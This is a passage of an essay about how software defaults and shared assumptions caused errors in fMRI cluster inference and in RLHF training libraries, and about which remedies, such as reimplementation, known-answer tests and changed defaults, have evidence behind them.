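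The original paper also overstated how many studies were affected by implying that its findings put about 40,000 publications in doubt. Nichols publicly regretted that number and made a rough new estimate. About 80 percent of the publications contained original data, 59 percent of those corrected for multiple tests, 79 percent of those used cluster inference, and 24 percent of those used a threshold of 0.01 or higher. Multiplying these gives about 3,600 papers, or 9 percent of the literature. The journal first declined to publish a correction because it changed an interpretation rather than a fact, but later agreed. In *Cluster failure revisited*, Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) put the number at about 2,500 of 23,000 studies.

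An affected study may still be right. Eklund and colleagues advise being very sceptical of clusters that barely reached significance, but think large clusters with very low p-values could remain significant under better methods.

AFNI's developers objected in *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates* (2017) that typical error rates were much lower than the highest, and called the conclusions "unnecessarily alarmist". The highest rate, 70 percent, came from one combination of dataset, test, software and smoothing. In *Reply to Cox et al. and Kessler et al* (2017), Eklund and colleagues give rates for another combination at the 0.01 threshold: 13 to 20 percent for SPM, 14 to 18 percent for FSL's simplest method and 23 to 31 percent for AFNI. These are about three to six times the intended 5 percent, which is still a serious error. Other critics thought the pretend tasks were unrealistic, so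 the 2018 paper used two new designs, which gave essentially the same results.

Eklund and colleagues, who criticised defaults, had also relied on one. They used the software's default of resampling the scans to a spatial resolution of two millimetres and did not discuss it. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in a commentary also titled *Cluster failure*, pointed out that the error rates depend heavily on this resolution.

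The publicity did not noticeably change what FSL users did. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* (Yeung, 2018) examined papers published in the first half of 2017. Only 23 percent of the FSL studies used 0.001 or a stricter threshold, compared with about 20 percent in Woo and colleagues' survey. Many of these studies were probably under way before the 2016 paper appeared, so a later survey might have found a larger change.

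### What replication can catch

Replication can catch some shared errors, so the premise that it can't is too strong. Repeating an fMRI study with new people can expose a false positive even with the same software, because a chance cluster in one group will often not appear in the same place in another. This protection is incomplete because false clusters do not appear evenly across the brain. Eklund and colleagues found them most often in the posterior cingulate, near the middle of the brain, in their earlier preprint, *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015).

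A systematic bias is hard to catch because it pushes every run in the same direction. Dividing PPO's loss by response length introduced such a bias. New prompts and random seeds would not have removed it. Two attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's reasoning model used code that contained the bias.

Using different code is a stronger test. Bowring, Maumet and Nichols reanalysed three published fMRI studies in SPM, FSL and AFNI and found that the choice of package can influence a study's final results, as they recall in *Erratum* (2020). Eklund and colleagues also compared packages, and when they investigated why AFNI's error rates were higher than the others', they found a bug in the function that calculates cluster sizes, although fixing it lowered the rates only slightly.

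However, all three packages had inflated error rates. Different teams had written them, but all relied on the same Gaussian assumption, so a result that appeared in all three could still have been wrong. Eklund and colleagues found the problem by testing the packages on data for which they knew the right answer. They also ran a permutation test, which estimates the effects of chance by repeatedly rearranging the data, without the Gaussian assumption. It gave the intended error rate for comparisons of two groups, though not for every analysis of a single group.

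The same limit applies to RLHF. Carefully rewriting the Bradley–Terry loss from its formula would avoid mistakes such as counting the padding, but the loss still could not represent cyclic preferences. Gao and colleagues came closer to the brain-imaging test by using a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment, which let them compare the score the policy was trained to maximize with a known standard.

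### The case for keeping common settings

Shared settings make studies easier to compare. If two research groups use the same PPO settings and change only the reward model, readers have fewer other explanations for a difference in the results. This is a reason for researchers to agree on settings, but researchers who each keep their library's defaults may still use different ones. *Exploring fMRI Results Space*, a comparison of the three brain-imaging packages, kept to each package's own defaults where possible. SPM and FSL smoothed the scans by 6 millimetres and AFNI by 4, and the paper acknowledges that choices like this make the differences between packages difficult to interpret. Even the same number can have different effects in different methods, as a β of 0.1 does in DPO and IPO.

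A beginner's own choice may also be worse than the default. SPM's default led most of its users to the better threshold, whereas about a third of AFNI users, who had to choose for themselves, picked 0.01 or a more lenient one. Many fMRI researchers instead followed a rule of thumb and counted any cluster of at least ten voxels at a threshold of 0.001. This rule had a 50 to 90 percent chance of producing a false cluster with nearly all the software tested in the 2015 preprint. Nichols also estimated that 13,000 papers had made no correction for multiple tests. In RLHF, a newcomer who adjusted β using a guide that described its effect backwards would probably do worse than one who kept the default.

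Defaults also limit how far researchers can adjust an analysis to get the result they want. A few studies in Yeung's survey used unusual thresholds such as 0.0125. Yeung warns that this could give the impression that the researchers had altered the thresholds to show the clusters they hoped for. A researcher who keeps the default avoids that suspicion, but could still choose the library whose default gives the better result.

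No study can vary every setting. Pan mentions a guide that lists 37 implementation details for PPO alone. If each had only two options, testing every combination would take about 137 billion runs, even with one seed each. Researchers can vary a few settings at a time, but they may miss defaults that matter only in combination, such as FSL's threshold and the Gaussian formula.

Finally, most of the known errors in the RLHF libraries were found because the code was open. Liu and colleagues could check five codebases for the length bias, and Tang and Munos could warn about particular projects. Eklund and colleagues published their scripts, and other teams, including some of their critics, used them to reproduce and extend the results. A company with private training code makes the same kinds of choices, but outsiders can't inspect them, so the number of known errors in open libraries isn't evidence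 that they contain more errors than private code.

The argument against relying on defaults is therefore strongest when a default is an unexamined assumption of the study and evidence that it matters is public or easy to obtain. An FSL user in 2010 had much less reason to doubt the 0.01 threshold than one in 2018. A student may not know of evidence that a supervisor or reviewer should know. The library's developers are in the best position to act on that evidence because they can change the default for everyone.

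### Remedies and the evidence for them

TRL's developers prefer explicit, duplicated code to shared abstractions. In version 1.0, the GRPO and RLOO trainers repeat large parts of each other almost line for line, and Hugging Face recommends separate trainers for DPO and KTO over a common parent class. The developers once wrote a shared interface for judging model outputs, but hardly anyone used it. They duplicate code mainly because shared code becomes outdated as methods change, but duplication could also make assumptions easier to find. The length division was hidden in a small helper function, and someone reading a trainer would be more likely to notice it if it were written out there. However, developers have to correct an error in every copy. Hugging Face reports that this is manageable, but doesn't report whether users notice more of the assumptions.

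TRL's separation of stable from experimental methods should protect users from unexpected changes, but it doesn't make the existing defaults correct. A promise of stability could even make developers slower to replace a poor default. Hugging Face gives no results on whether the separation has reduced errors.

The planned training warnings are also untested. One would appear when the rewards within a group hardly differ, which leaves GRPO almost nothing to learn from, and would suggest revising the reward function. This could save a beginner days of work. But it detects runs that are visibly failing, whereas the fMRI errors looked like ordinary significant results, and a run with the length bias can show a rising reward and no sign of trouble. The warnings also need thresholds, which will be new defaults.

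Code review does not fill this gap yet. Pan examined 88 code changes that added recent methods to the libraries. Reviewers raised concerns about design in 50 of them and about tests or documentation in 39, but only 26 of the discussions included any training results. Developers may have tested more methods privately, but users can't see those results.

Independent reimplementation has the best record of finding errors in RLHF code. Huang and colleagues rebuilt the summarisation pipeline from scratch and found details that the original paper had omitted or misstated. No one has measured what share of errors this method catches, and it takes a great deal of work. A reimplementation is also less independent than it looks if it borrows functions from the old code, as verl did when it took its KL estimates from TRL. Tests with known answers are a useful supplement and often take less work. The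 toy problem with 100 options was enough to show that some KL penalties had the wrong gradient.

Reporting the library version and the full configuration lets readers find out later which studies used a faulty default. In Woo and colleagues' survey of brain imaging, 607 studies used clusters, and 123 of those did not report enough to determine the threshold. Eklund and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone could redo the problematic analyses, because so few researchers had archived and shared their data. Complete reporting would not have prevented the errors, and none of these studies tests whether it makes researchers more careful.

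The most direct remedy is to change the default. Woo and colleagues recommended 0.001 as the default lower limit for the threshold, and the habits of SPM and FSL users suggest that most people would follow it. Similarly, Nichols notes that in FSL the permutation test is the default for studies of brain structure but not for fMRI, where researchers rarely use it. These are comparisons between different groups of users, not experiments, but they are the best available evidence that changing the default would change practice.
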